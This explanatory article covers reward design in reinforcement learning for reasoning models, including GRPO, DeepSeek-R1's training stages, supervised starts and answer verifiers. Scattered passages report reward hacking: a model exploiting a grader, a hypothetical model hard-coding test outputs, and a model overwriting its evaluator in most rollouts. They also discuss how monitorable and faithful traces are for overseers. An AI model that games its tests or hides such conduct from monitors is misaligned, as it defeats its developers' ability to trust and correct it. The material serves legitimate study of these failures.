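# Reward design and readable reasoning in reinforcement learning for language models

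## Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces: the background

Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces trains language models to work through a problem in writing before they answer it. The model receives a question, writes out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then gives a final answer addressed to the user. It earns a numerical reward that depends on whether the answer is right. Developers use the method mostly for mathematics, coding, science and logic, where a program can easily check an answer. Because the reward usually depends on the final answer alone, it doesn't encourage the model to keep the trace readable. Traces may switch languages halfway through an argument or become hard to read in other ways, so developers who want readable traces have to add something to the training.

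Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. A base model may have learned a good deal of mathematics, but it does not reliably answer questions. It may continue an exam question with another exam question. One way to change that is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, so that it imitates their content and style. If the examples include worked reasoning, the model also picks up its layout, language and tone. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-rated attempts more likely.

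*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes fine-tuning on human examples and reinforcement learning as methods that make up for each other's weaknesses. Fine-tuning limits a model to the ways people reason. Reinforcement learning allows other ways, but it needs a reliable reward. Where developers cannot define one, as in creative writing, the model may learn to raise its score without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

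### Why the reward depends on the final answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or a reference answer determines the reward, and the checker is called the verifier. If the answer to a mathematics question is 12, the verifier returns 1 when the model's answer is 12 and 0 otherwise. The text before the answer does not affect the result. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness was too difficult to determine.

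An alternative is to grade each step of the working, usually with a second model trained for the purpose (a process reward model). DeepSeek tried this and gave it up after running into three problems. First, it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit flaws in the grader (reward hacking), and retraining the grader takes more compute and complicates training. DeepSeek reported these problems as part of its own failed attempts and said explicitly that they did not show the approach to be unworkable.

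DeepSeek also left the trace alone because it wanted to see what the training would produce unaided. It avoided telling the model to reflect on its work or to prefer any particular strategy, and it left the model similarly free in how it wrote down its reasoning.

### GRPO and the advantage

DeepSeek trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of complete outputs, called rollouts, and the verifier scores each one. In one DeepSeek run, on a model with 32 billion parameters, every training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically as large as the first, to estimate how well an unfinished output will turn out. DeepSeek argued that such estimates are especially difficult for long traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has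 written. GRPO does not need the second network because it compares the rollouts with one another.

The result of the comparison is the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update for each rollout. It is the rollout's reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

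Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose that four rollouts for one question earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. This calculation divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by the number of rollouts, the convention in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which applies GRPO to questions about video. Dividing by one less than that number would give advantages of about ±0.87, with the same signs.

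If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, the numerator and the standard deviation would both be zero. A common remedy, used in *ReMaRL* (2026) for example, is to add a small constant to the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, and the accuracy reward gives no direction for the update. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for Nature, said of the case of 15 wrong guesses, "There is no learning signal whatsoever" (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right, and DeepSeek's early experiments fit this. Two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress on competition mathematics and tended to repeat themselves as their outputs grew longer, while models with 32 billion parameters or more improved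 substantially.

Once GRPO has the advantages, it raises the probability of rollouts with positive ones and lowers the probability of the rest. The quantity it maximizes for each rollout is

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For a rollout with a positive advantage, the gain stops growing once $\rho_i$ passes $1+\varepsilon$, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. GRPO also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, an earlier copy that DeepSeek replaced from time to time with the latest version so that a long run could still travel far from its starting point.

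Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, which is what matters most for readability. Suppose the first of the four rollouts above reached its correct answer in plain English and the fourth reached it after drifting into Chinese. Both get +1, so the update reinforces the drift into Chinese along with the mathematics.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied this training directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first doing supervised fine-tuning on example traces, and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In a short prompt, DeepSeek told the model to give its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own tags. One reward depended on whether the answer was correct and another on whether the reasoning was inside its tags, but neither depended on how the model worded the reasoning.

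DeepSeek measured the gain in accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about two correct answers to between eleven and twelve. Human entrants typically get four to six. The 77.9% figure comes from the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*; the January 2025 version gave 71.0%. Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that DeepSeek also toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model and added technical detail after comments from Nature's reviewers.

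The traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although training did not reward length. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest self-checking, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

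But the traces were hard to read, and they mixed English with Chinese. The training questions were each in one of these languages, as was much of the base model's training text. DeepSeek also reported that responses often lacked the formatting that would let a user find the answer. On IF-Eval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 46.6%, below its base model's 58.6%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges general-purpose responses, it scored 24.7%, against 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base. These two tests assess what the user receives, not the trace, so they are only indirect evidence about readable reasoning, but they suggest that training for correct answers had left the model generally poor at communicating. DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-R1, which adds an initial supervised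 stage and a reward for keeping to one language.

It is somewhat uncertain how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning alone. Science News noted that the base model's web training text may have included outputs from other companies' models, as DeepSeek acknowledged, so the base model could have learned from machine-written reasoning before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek addressed this with a smaller experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates without initial supervised training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. That is far below the 77.9% in the main experiment, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to reasoning traces from other models.

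AI systems have since surpassed these scores. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard that combines the 2024 and 2025 exams, no longer adds new models because the results have saturated. In its last update, on April 16, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13%, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked 52nd with 73.96%. By September 2026, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had both reached 100% on the 2026 AIME, according to results from the testing site MathArena reproduced in *TCSAlgBench* (2026). In July 2026, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores on the much harder International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's article in The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. DeepSeek-R1-Zero remains a useful case study because its makers published the method in unusual detail, including the parts that went badly.

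### Who needs a readable trace

Users are the most obvious readers of reasoning traces. Someone who asks a question in English and sees the reasoning switch to Chinese will probably no longer be able to follow it. DeepSeek described its motive for cleaning up the traces as "primarily product-driven", with an emphasis on user experience. It also acknowledged that reasoning in a natural, first-person voice may elicit "unwarranted trust".

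Developers read traces to find out what training is doing. They can't tell from a flat accuracy curve why a model isn't improving, but they can see the problem when a trace repeats the same paragraph until it runs out of space. DeepSeek counted words like "wait" for a similar purpose. Such diagnostics can fail, since an English word list will miss second thoughts that the model writes in Chinese.

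Overseers, the people or monitoring programs that look for conduct a final answer would not reveal, also read traces. A coding model might write in its trace that it will hard-code the expected outputs, then submit a program that passes every test. Monitorability is how reliably an observer can infer such conduct from a trace. Readability helps, but a trace can have one without the other. A monitoring program that handles both English and Chinese may understand a trace that baffles a user, and a fluent trace doesn't help an overseer detect the hard-coding if it never mentions it.

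So the three audiences do not always want the same thing. A user may prefer a tidy rewrite, but tidying risks removing the evidence that a developer or an overseer is looking for.

### Readable, correct and faithful

A readable trace can be incorrect, and neither readability nor correctness guarantees that it is faithful. Researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer. For example, a model asked to multiply 17 by 24 could produce four different traces that all end in the right answer, 408.

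- In one, the model splits the product into 340 and 68, adds them, and does in fact get its answer this way.
- Another is just as clear but gives the second part as 58, and then writes 408 anyway. It is readable and wrong.
- A third matches the first word for word, except that the model had the answer memorized from its training data and the arithmetic played no part. It is readable and correct, but unfaithful.
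- The last contains sound working that the model really used, half in English and half in Chinese.

An accuracy reward gives each of them 1. If they made up a GRPO group, every advantage would be zero.

Kambhampati's main objection to reading too much into traces starts from the same fact. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, every token on the way to a correct answer earned credit, including tangents and dead ends. He told Science News that it was strange to train a system only on outcomes and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process." He is right about the reward, since an outcome reward does not favor faithful traces over unfaithful ones, but this does not establish that the traces are unfaithful. A dead end can be a real part of a search, and the model's accuracy rose as its traces grew longer, which is at least compatible with the written steps helping to produce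 the answers. Settling the question for a given model would require testing whether changing the trace changes the answer. A reward for staying in one language would not help settle it. Of the four traces above, that reward would lower the score of only the last, which was both correct and faithful.

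## Preparing the supervised start

A supervised start, or cold start, shows a model what a readable reasoning trace looks like before reinforcement learning begins. The developer fine-tunes the base model on questions with good traces and answers, then runs GRPO on the result. For DeepSeek-R1's supervised start, DeepSeek took most of the raw material from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces were hard to read, and rewrote the prose while keeping the reasoning.

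### How DeepSeek made the examples

The supplement to the version of the paper in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives the fullest account. In outline, the procedure was:

1. Gather thousands of varied, high-quality reasoning questions.
2. Sample several outputs per question from DeepSeek-R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each token, and 1.0 is high enough for the attempts to differ noticeably.
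3. Keep only outputs with a correct final answer and a readable form. For mathematics, DeepSeek compared answers with SymPy, an algebra program that can recognize 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. Simple rules caught repetition and mixed languages.
4. Have people rewrite some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style.
5. Give these rewrites to a language model as examples, and have it rewrite more traces in the same way. Where a trace mixed languages, DeepSeek told its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to translate it into the language of the question.
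6. Have people check the model's rewrites for quality and consistency.

DeepSeek doesn't spell out which mixed-language traces it discarded at step 3 and which it translated at step 5.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero usually gave only the bare result in the part addressed to the user, so DeepSeek-V3 wrote a short worked solution from each trace, under instructions to stay consistent with the trace and add no new steps. For very easy questions, such as 1 + 1, DeepSeek-V3 wrote brief traces from scratch so that the examples would include some short ones. For the programming questions, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. The sites' original test cases were not public, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated new ones. DeepSeek kept the tests that correct submissions passed and incorrect ones failed.

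DeepSeek wanted each trace to be written in the first person, starting with an effort to understand the problem and then working through it in detail, with reflection and checking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek made this change for the product reason described earlier, that users find the first-person voice more intuitive and engaging. It also warned about unwarranted trust, and said that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and are not a sign of human-like intelligence. The warning matters to anyone who reads these traces as evidence, because annotators chose the first-person style.

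Rewriting a trace also weakens its connection to the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached the verified answer through its original text, which may have been partly in Chinese, but the training example pairs that answer with the rewritten text. These examples taught DeepSeek-R1 to write the way a person might explain a solution, which may not be how the solution was reached. This doesn't make DeepSeek-R1's own traces unfaithful, since it writes each trace before its answer.

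### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 went through two rounds of supervised training and two of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published scores for the three checkpoints in between, which it named Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

Dev1 is the base model after two or three passes through the small set of examples, before any reinforcement learning. Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, much as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero but with an added reward for keeping the trace in one language. To make Dev3, DeepSeek had Dev2 write a far larger set of examples, then fine-tuned the base model on them instead of continuing from Dev2. DeepSeek-R1 is Dev3 after 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences for responses to general requests added in the last 400.

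The second set had about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek sampled several outputs and kept the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". The remaining 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks.

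The table gives scores in percent from *DeepSeek-R1*. CNMO is China's national high-school mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems.

| Checkpoint | Training since the base model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
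| Dev1 | small supervised set | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | small supervised set, then reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | large supervised set | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 | large supervised set, then reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

### Why the table does not give the price of readability

Dev1 scores lower than R1-Zero by 19 points on AIME, 30 on CNMO and 10 on GPQA. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the supervised set. The two models are hardly comparable, though, since R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning and Dev1 through none, so the drop may not be an effect of making the traces readable.

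Dev2 is a fairer match for R1-Zero, and the gap is much smaller, at 4 points on AIME (a little over half a question), 14 on CNMO and 5 on GPQA. But the two models differ in more than readability. Only Dev2 had the language reward. R1-Zero's accuracy also jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised its output limit to 65,536 tokens, while the limit in Dev2's training stayed at 32,768. The higher limit may account for some of the remaining gap.

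The coding scores are also evidence against the idea that readable traces generally lower performance. The LiveCodeBench score rose by 7.5 points with the small supervised set alone and kept rising after that.

Dev3 is the most informative row. It had no reinforcement learning of its own and learned by imitating traces that DeepSeek had filtered for readability, yet it matched R1-Zero on AIME. Readable traces can evidently support that level of accuracy on AIME, at least when a model trained with reinforcement learning has found the solutions first. Recovery was incomplete on the other two tests, with the final model still 9 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4 points below on GPQA.

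Isolating the effect of readability would require two runs with the same questions, number of examples and reinforcement learning, one starting from raw R1-Zero traces and the other from the rewritten versions. The table contains no such pair, and none of its columns measures how readable the traces were. The supplement links DeepSeek-R1's performance on IF-Eval to instruction-following data in the final stages, but Dev1 had already gained 25 of the 37 points that separate R1-Zero from DeepSeek-R1.

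The revised figures also weaken one of DeepSeek's early claims. In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company wrote that carefully designed supervised examples had led to better performance than R1-Zero's. R1-Zero's AIME score was then 71.0, almost 9 points below the final model's. With the later figure of 77.9, the final model leads by only 2 points, and R1-Zero scores higher on CNMO and GPQA.

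Creating the supervised examples took relatively little compute. DeepSeek estimated 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000, compared with 101,000 hours for training R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1. The estimate covers only GPU rental, not the annotators' pay. A developer who follows the same recipe also needs a model like R1-Zero to produce the raw traces.

### Starting with or without examples

In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral ran a cleaner comparison by training three versions of a 24-billion-parameter model: one only on example traces, one only by reinforcement learning, and one on the traces and then by reinforcement learning. The third became Magistral Small. The traces came from a larger model, Magistral Medium.

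| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | 86.7 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| AIME 2025, majority of 64 answers | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (v5) | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |

Mistral concluded that the combination was best, and for single answers it was, except on GPQA, where reinforcement learning alone was slightly ahead. With majority voting on AIME 2024, the model trained only on examples came first. AIME 2025 is a better guide than AIME 2024, because Mistral used the 2024 exam to choose which supervised checkpoint to continue from. The combined model also had the most training of the three, so its good results are not surprising.

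The comparison measures accuracy but not readability. Mistral rewarded correct structure and consistent language during reinforcement learning, so even the model without reasoning examples was pushed somewhat toward tidy traces. Magistral Medium itself went from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 without any reasoning examples. However, it started from an instruction-tuned model that could already answer questions in an orderly way, and a base model has more to learn.

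A much smaller experiment bears more directly on readability. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas had scored better on a benchmark. With reinforcement learning alone, the model reached 72.7% but stopped writing any reasoning partway through training. It still received the format reward, which required only the tags. When the researchers penalized responses shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences to fill the space. After a supervised start on a small set of traces drawn from explanations in published papers, it scored 71.4% and wrote coherent reasoning before its answer.

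So the supervised start lowered accuracy by a little over one point here and produced a trace worth reading. Mule and colleagues judged coherence by inspecting the outputs, not by a score. Reasoning may also disappear unusually easily on this task, since the same model did best, at 77.1%, when they trained it to give the label with no reasoning.

Examples can also matter when the reward is poor. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested Llama models, including one with 3 billion parameters, with few training questions, with noisy rewards, and with rewards that the model derived from its own answers. The models learned substantially only if they were first fine-tuned on explicit reasoning traces. Models fine-tuned on the same targets without the reasoning did not generalize when questions were scarce or when the reward was based on the model's own majority answer.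 Fine-tuning on the traces also raised the study's measure of reasoning faithfulness.

But a badly chosen supervised start may be no better than none. *ASTER* (2026) compared several starts for a 4-billion-parameter model that learns to call software tools while it reasons. When the examples contained only a few short tool calls, the model learned to check only shallowly, and after reinforcement learning it did no better than the version with no supervised start.

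Reinforcement learning alone may be enough if the model already writes orderly answers and only accuracy matters. The case for starting with supervised examples is considerably stronger for a base model, or for a task where the model can earn its reward without writing out its reasoning.

### How many examples, and for how long

Very few examples can be enough to teach structure. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 35.0% and left poorly formatted traces. A start on several thousand correct worked solutions raised the final score to 60.7%. They then tried just eight examples, each a three-line trace that claimed to add two numbers and got the sum wrong. The final score was 69.3%. (A question counts as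 solved here if either of two attempts is right.)

Eight correct sums gave only 60.9%, which is odd because wrong arithmetic presumably doesn't help. But the wrong sums did better at only two of the six set sizes tested, so results probably vary widely between runs. The broader pattern is more convincing. Misra and colleagues also inserted realistic errors into the worked solutions, in 360 different combinations. As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, accuracy after supervised training fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, but average accuracy after reinforcement learning stayed within half a point of the uncorrupted result. They concluded that supervised training teaches form and that reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning itself. This is only somewhat encouraging for readability, because the form in their experiments was a pair of tags and a line of arithmetic, and eight examples are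 unlikely to teach a model to stay clear over thousands of tokens.

Using more examples in the supervised start does not always improve the final result. *SPEAR* (2026) varied the share of a fixed training set used for the supervised start, in steps of 10%, with a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. About 30% gave the best final result. *SPEAR* suggests that too much imitation reduces exploration during reinforcement learning. The result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that every question used for the supervised start left one fewer for reinforcement learning. The 30% figure therefore describes how to divide a fixed training set, not how many examples a model needs.

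Repeating the supervised data too many times can itself make reinforcement learning less effective. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on its supervised mathematics data for two passes with one trained for 32. Before reinforcement learning, the two were about equally accurate on MATH-500, at 15.2% and 15.8%. But the entropy of the second model's token choices, a measure of how widely it spread probability across alternatives, had fallen from 0.184 to 0.024, and it gained much less from reinforcement learning. GRPO learns little from near-identical rollouts, but that can't fully explain the result, because the over-trained model had larger gradients even though its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues recovered some of the lost ability to learn by averaging the model's weights with those of the base model and resetting the most over-confident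 neurons. DeepSeek's two or three passes are at the safe end of this range.

This makes it hard to choose a starting checkpoint by its supervised performance. Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models from stronger supervised checkpoints can perform much worse than models from weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning. It attributes this to the mismatch between the supervised examples, which the model didn't write, and the rollouts it later learns from. A practical alternative is to look at the rollouts. In *HaPRL* (2026), a project on searching images, the checkpoints with lower supervised loss often got stuck in loops, so the researchers sampled outputs on 20 held-out questions and compared how often each checkpoint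 answered, how often it ran too long and its average response length.

### How varied the examples should be

DeepSeek's rewriting made the examples more similar in style. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they should still vary in how they solve problems.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, drew two equal-sized sets from one pool of correct solutions. The solutions in one set followed similar sequences of steps, which they called routes, while those in the other followed routes that differed as much as possible. Two 7-billion-parameter models, one started on each set, then went through the same reinforcement learning. On puzzles from families absent from the supervised data, with eight attempts at each, the model that began with varied routes had a solve rate 16.9 percentage points higher. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 questions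 that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other model solved. Varied selection still gained 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten mathematics tests even when one model wrote every candidate solution.

Their explanation is that varied examples lead to more mixed groups, in which some rollouts succeed and some fail, and GRPO needs that contrast. If each of $G$ rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

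$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight rollouts per question, only about 8% of groups contain both successes and failures if each rollout has a 1% chance of success, compared with 57% at a 10% chance. Helping the model sometimes solve a few hard questions can therefore do more for later training than improving on questions it already answers well. On 64 mathematics questions, the model with varied examples had slightly lower average accuracy than the one with similar examples, but it produced mixed groups for more of the questions (54.7% versus 46.9%).

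In principle, variety in solution routes doesn't conflict with readability, since a rewriter can put ten different proofs into the same clear English if it leaves the steps unchanged. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and their automatic measure of routes partly reflects differences in wording. Variety in the questions seems to matter too. Mistral found that the supervised start needed a broad range of problems, whereas reinforcement learning worked best on a small set of clean, difficult ones. In the supervised data, Mistral gave extra weight to questions that Magistral Medium seldom solved.

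### Whether the style survives later training

Some habits from the supervised stage last through reinforcement learning. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models that had started with varied routes still had 15 to 17% more varied wording afterward, on the researchers' measure. Bad habits can last too. *HaPRL* removed 700 examples full of repeated sentences or phrases for recovering from mistakes, because both survived supervised training and reappeared as endless loops in the rollouts. Gains in ability can also persist, even when later training never revisits the skill. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a model that had learned from reasoning traces about images kept or extended its lead through reinforcement learning on text alone.

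Readability seems less secure. Language mixing returned during DeepSeek's first reinforcement stage despite the supervised start. Even with a reward against it, the company had to filter that stage's output for mixed languages and long paragraphs before using it as training data. In the forecasting experiment by Mule and colleagues, one variant of GRPO gradually shortened the traces despite the supervised start, until they contained superficial reasons, such as one idea being "more recent", when the model had no information about dates.

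*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) examined such a shift in more detail. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of short and fully worked solutions, then applied GRPO. The model came to favor fully worked solutions because they were more often correct, and by the end of training its outputs were qualitatively different from any of the examples.

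The same pressure can undo a style that a developer has taught the model. In *ORION* (2025), researchers trained a model to reason in a compact notation, which cut its traces to about a tenth of their length. When they allowed outputs of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, the model drifted back to its old, wordy style. They thought this was probably because long traces sometimes reached correct answers and so earned reward. Because an accuracy reward gives the model no incentive to keep the style of the supervised examples, DeepSeek and Mistral both continued to reward consistent language after the supervised stage.

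## Scoring answers in mathematics, code, science and logic

Rewards for language or format are added to a reward for getting the answer right. A program assigns that reward by scoring each output as a number, using a method that depends on the subject. *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 80,000 reasoning questions for reinforcement learning, all in Chinese or English.

| Domain | Questions | What the model must produce | How the program scores it |
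|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | a number, expression or equation | compares it with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | a program | runs it on hidden tests |
| Science | 22,000 | one of four to eight options | compares the choice with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | an option or a puzzle solution | compares the choice or checks the solution |

The number of code questions is uncertain. DeepSeek's table counts 17,000 contest and bug-fixing questions combined, but its text describes 17,000 contest questions plus 8,000 bug-fixing problems.

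Similar methods are still in use. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model, scoring mathematics by exact matching, code by pass-or-fail tests, and each type of logic puzzle with its own checking program.

### Mathematics

Suppose a question asks how likely two dice are to add up to a multiple of 3. The reference answer is 1/3. The model goes through the 36 combinations, finds 12 that fit, and writes "12/36." in the answer box that the format rules require, full stop included. A verifier like the one in *Magistral* then works in four steps:

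1. It finds the last box in the output and extracts the contents.
2. It normalizes them, which means stripping the full stop, spaces and typesetting commands and reading the rest as a fraction.
3. It subtracts the reference answer with SymPy. Since 12/36 − 1/3 = 0, the two are equal.
4. It returns the reward. DeepSeek would give 1. Mistral would give 0.9, on top of the 0.1 that any correctly formatted output earns.

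A cruder verifier that compares the text character by character would give this answer 0. The effect on training depends on the other rollouts in the group. If they all wrote 1/3, GRPO only teaches the model to reduce its fractions. If they were all wrong, every rollout scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, even though one rollout solved it.

Such rejections are common. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and ran the rewrites through four verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of the Math-Verify library disagreed on half of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. With the default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop could cause an accepted answer to be rejected. That configuration accepted all 2,062 unreduced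 fractions, while a verifier built on SymPy crashed on every one. The dice answer could therefore receive 1, 0 or an error message, depending on the software.

Xin also found a verifier that accepted wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. This error doesn't affect AIME questions, whose answers stop at 999, but it would affect a counting problem with a large answer. These rates describe the software, not a training run, because models don't produce all of the rewrites equally often.

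In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured errors on real outputs instead. They tested three rule-based verifiers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average. That share fell to 78% on the hardest mathematics set and to below 60% on general science questions. The rules failed, for instance, to match 3 hours with 180 minutes. The problem was worse for stronger models, because they solve more of the questions whose answers have an awkward form.

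### Code

One of DeepSeek's prompts for generating tests contains a typical contest problem. The program receives a string of up to 100,000 letters and a number $k$, and must count the substrings in which every letter present appears exactly $k$ times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. For "igigee" and $k=2$, the answer is 3, because "igig", "ee" and the whole string meet both conditions.

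A rollout might write a program that examines every substring. The program would get the example right, but a string of 100,000 letters has about 5 billion substrings. A valid substring with $m$ different letters must be exactly $mk$ letters long, so a better program would try at most 26 lengths, or 2.6 million substrings.

In *Magistral*, the verifier takes the first code block in the answer and, if it is C++, allows 10 seconds to compile it. It then picks 20 available tests at random and gives the program 4 seconds and 300 MB of memory for each. If two of the tests use very long strings, a program that runs out of time on those two gets no reward for correctness, even if it passes the other 18. A program that passes all 20 earns 0.9. The verifier uses the same 20 tests for every rollout of a question, so no rollout scores higher just because its tests were easier.

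Sampling tests lets some bugs through. If only one of 100 tests exposes a bug, a random sample of 20 will miss it 80% of the time. The full set of tests may also be too weak. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more extensive set rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. Tests for real software can be weaker still. A program that searched for loopholes found an incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from public code repositories.

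Weak tests may still do limited damage in training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak tests with training on stronger ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, and the model did not exploit the weak tests more as training went on. The results are much worse if the model can edit the tests. The review describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a small model learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of rollouts, and its true success rate ended at 1.2%.

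Having a model write new tests does not necessarily solve the problem. In one audit, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. DeepSeek guards against this by checking its generated tests against known correct submissions.

### Partial credit for code

The slow program above gets the same score as one that doesn't compile. Mistral tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed, which would give the slow program nine tenths of the credit. Training discards a group if all its rewards are equal, and with partial credit Mistral discarded a third as much data. But after 250 steps, the 24-billion-parameter model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than with all-or-nothing rewards, and its outputs had lengthened more slowly. Mistral suspected that partial credit rewards incorrect solutions and is more sensitive to trivial differences between programs. In the example, partial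 credit would teach the model that examining every substring is nearly right, although the problem is meant to require a faster method.

The case for partial credit is stronger when a model almost never succeeds. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing one exact line from a film. Qwen2-7B, which produced the line about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The researchers found that a reward for getting closer to the target could teach behavior that a model rarely showed at first, provided the reward was accurate. A film quotation is an easy case because every corrected letter brings the model closer, whereas a program that passes more tests is not necessarily closer to a correct algorithm.

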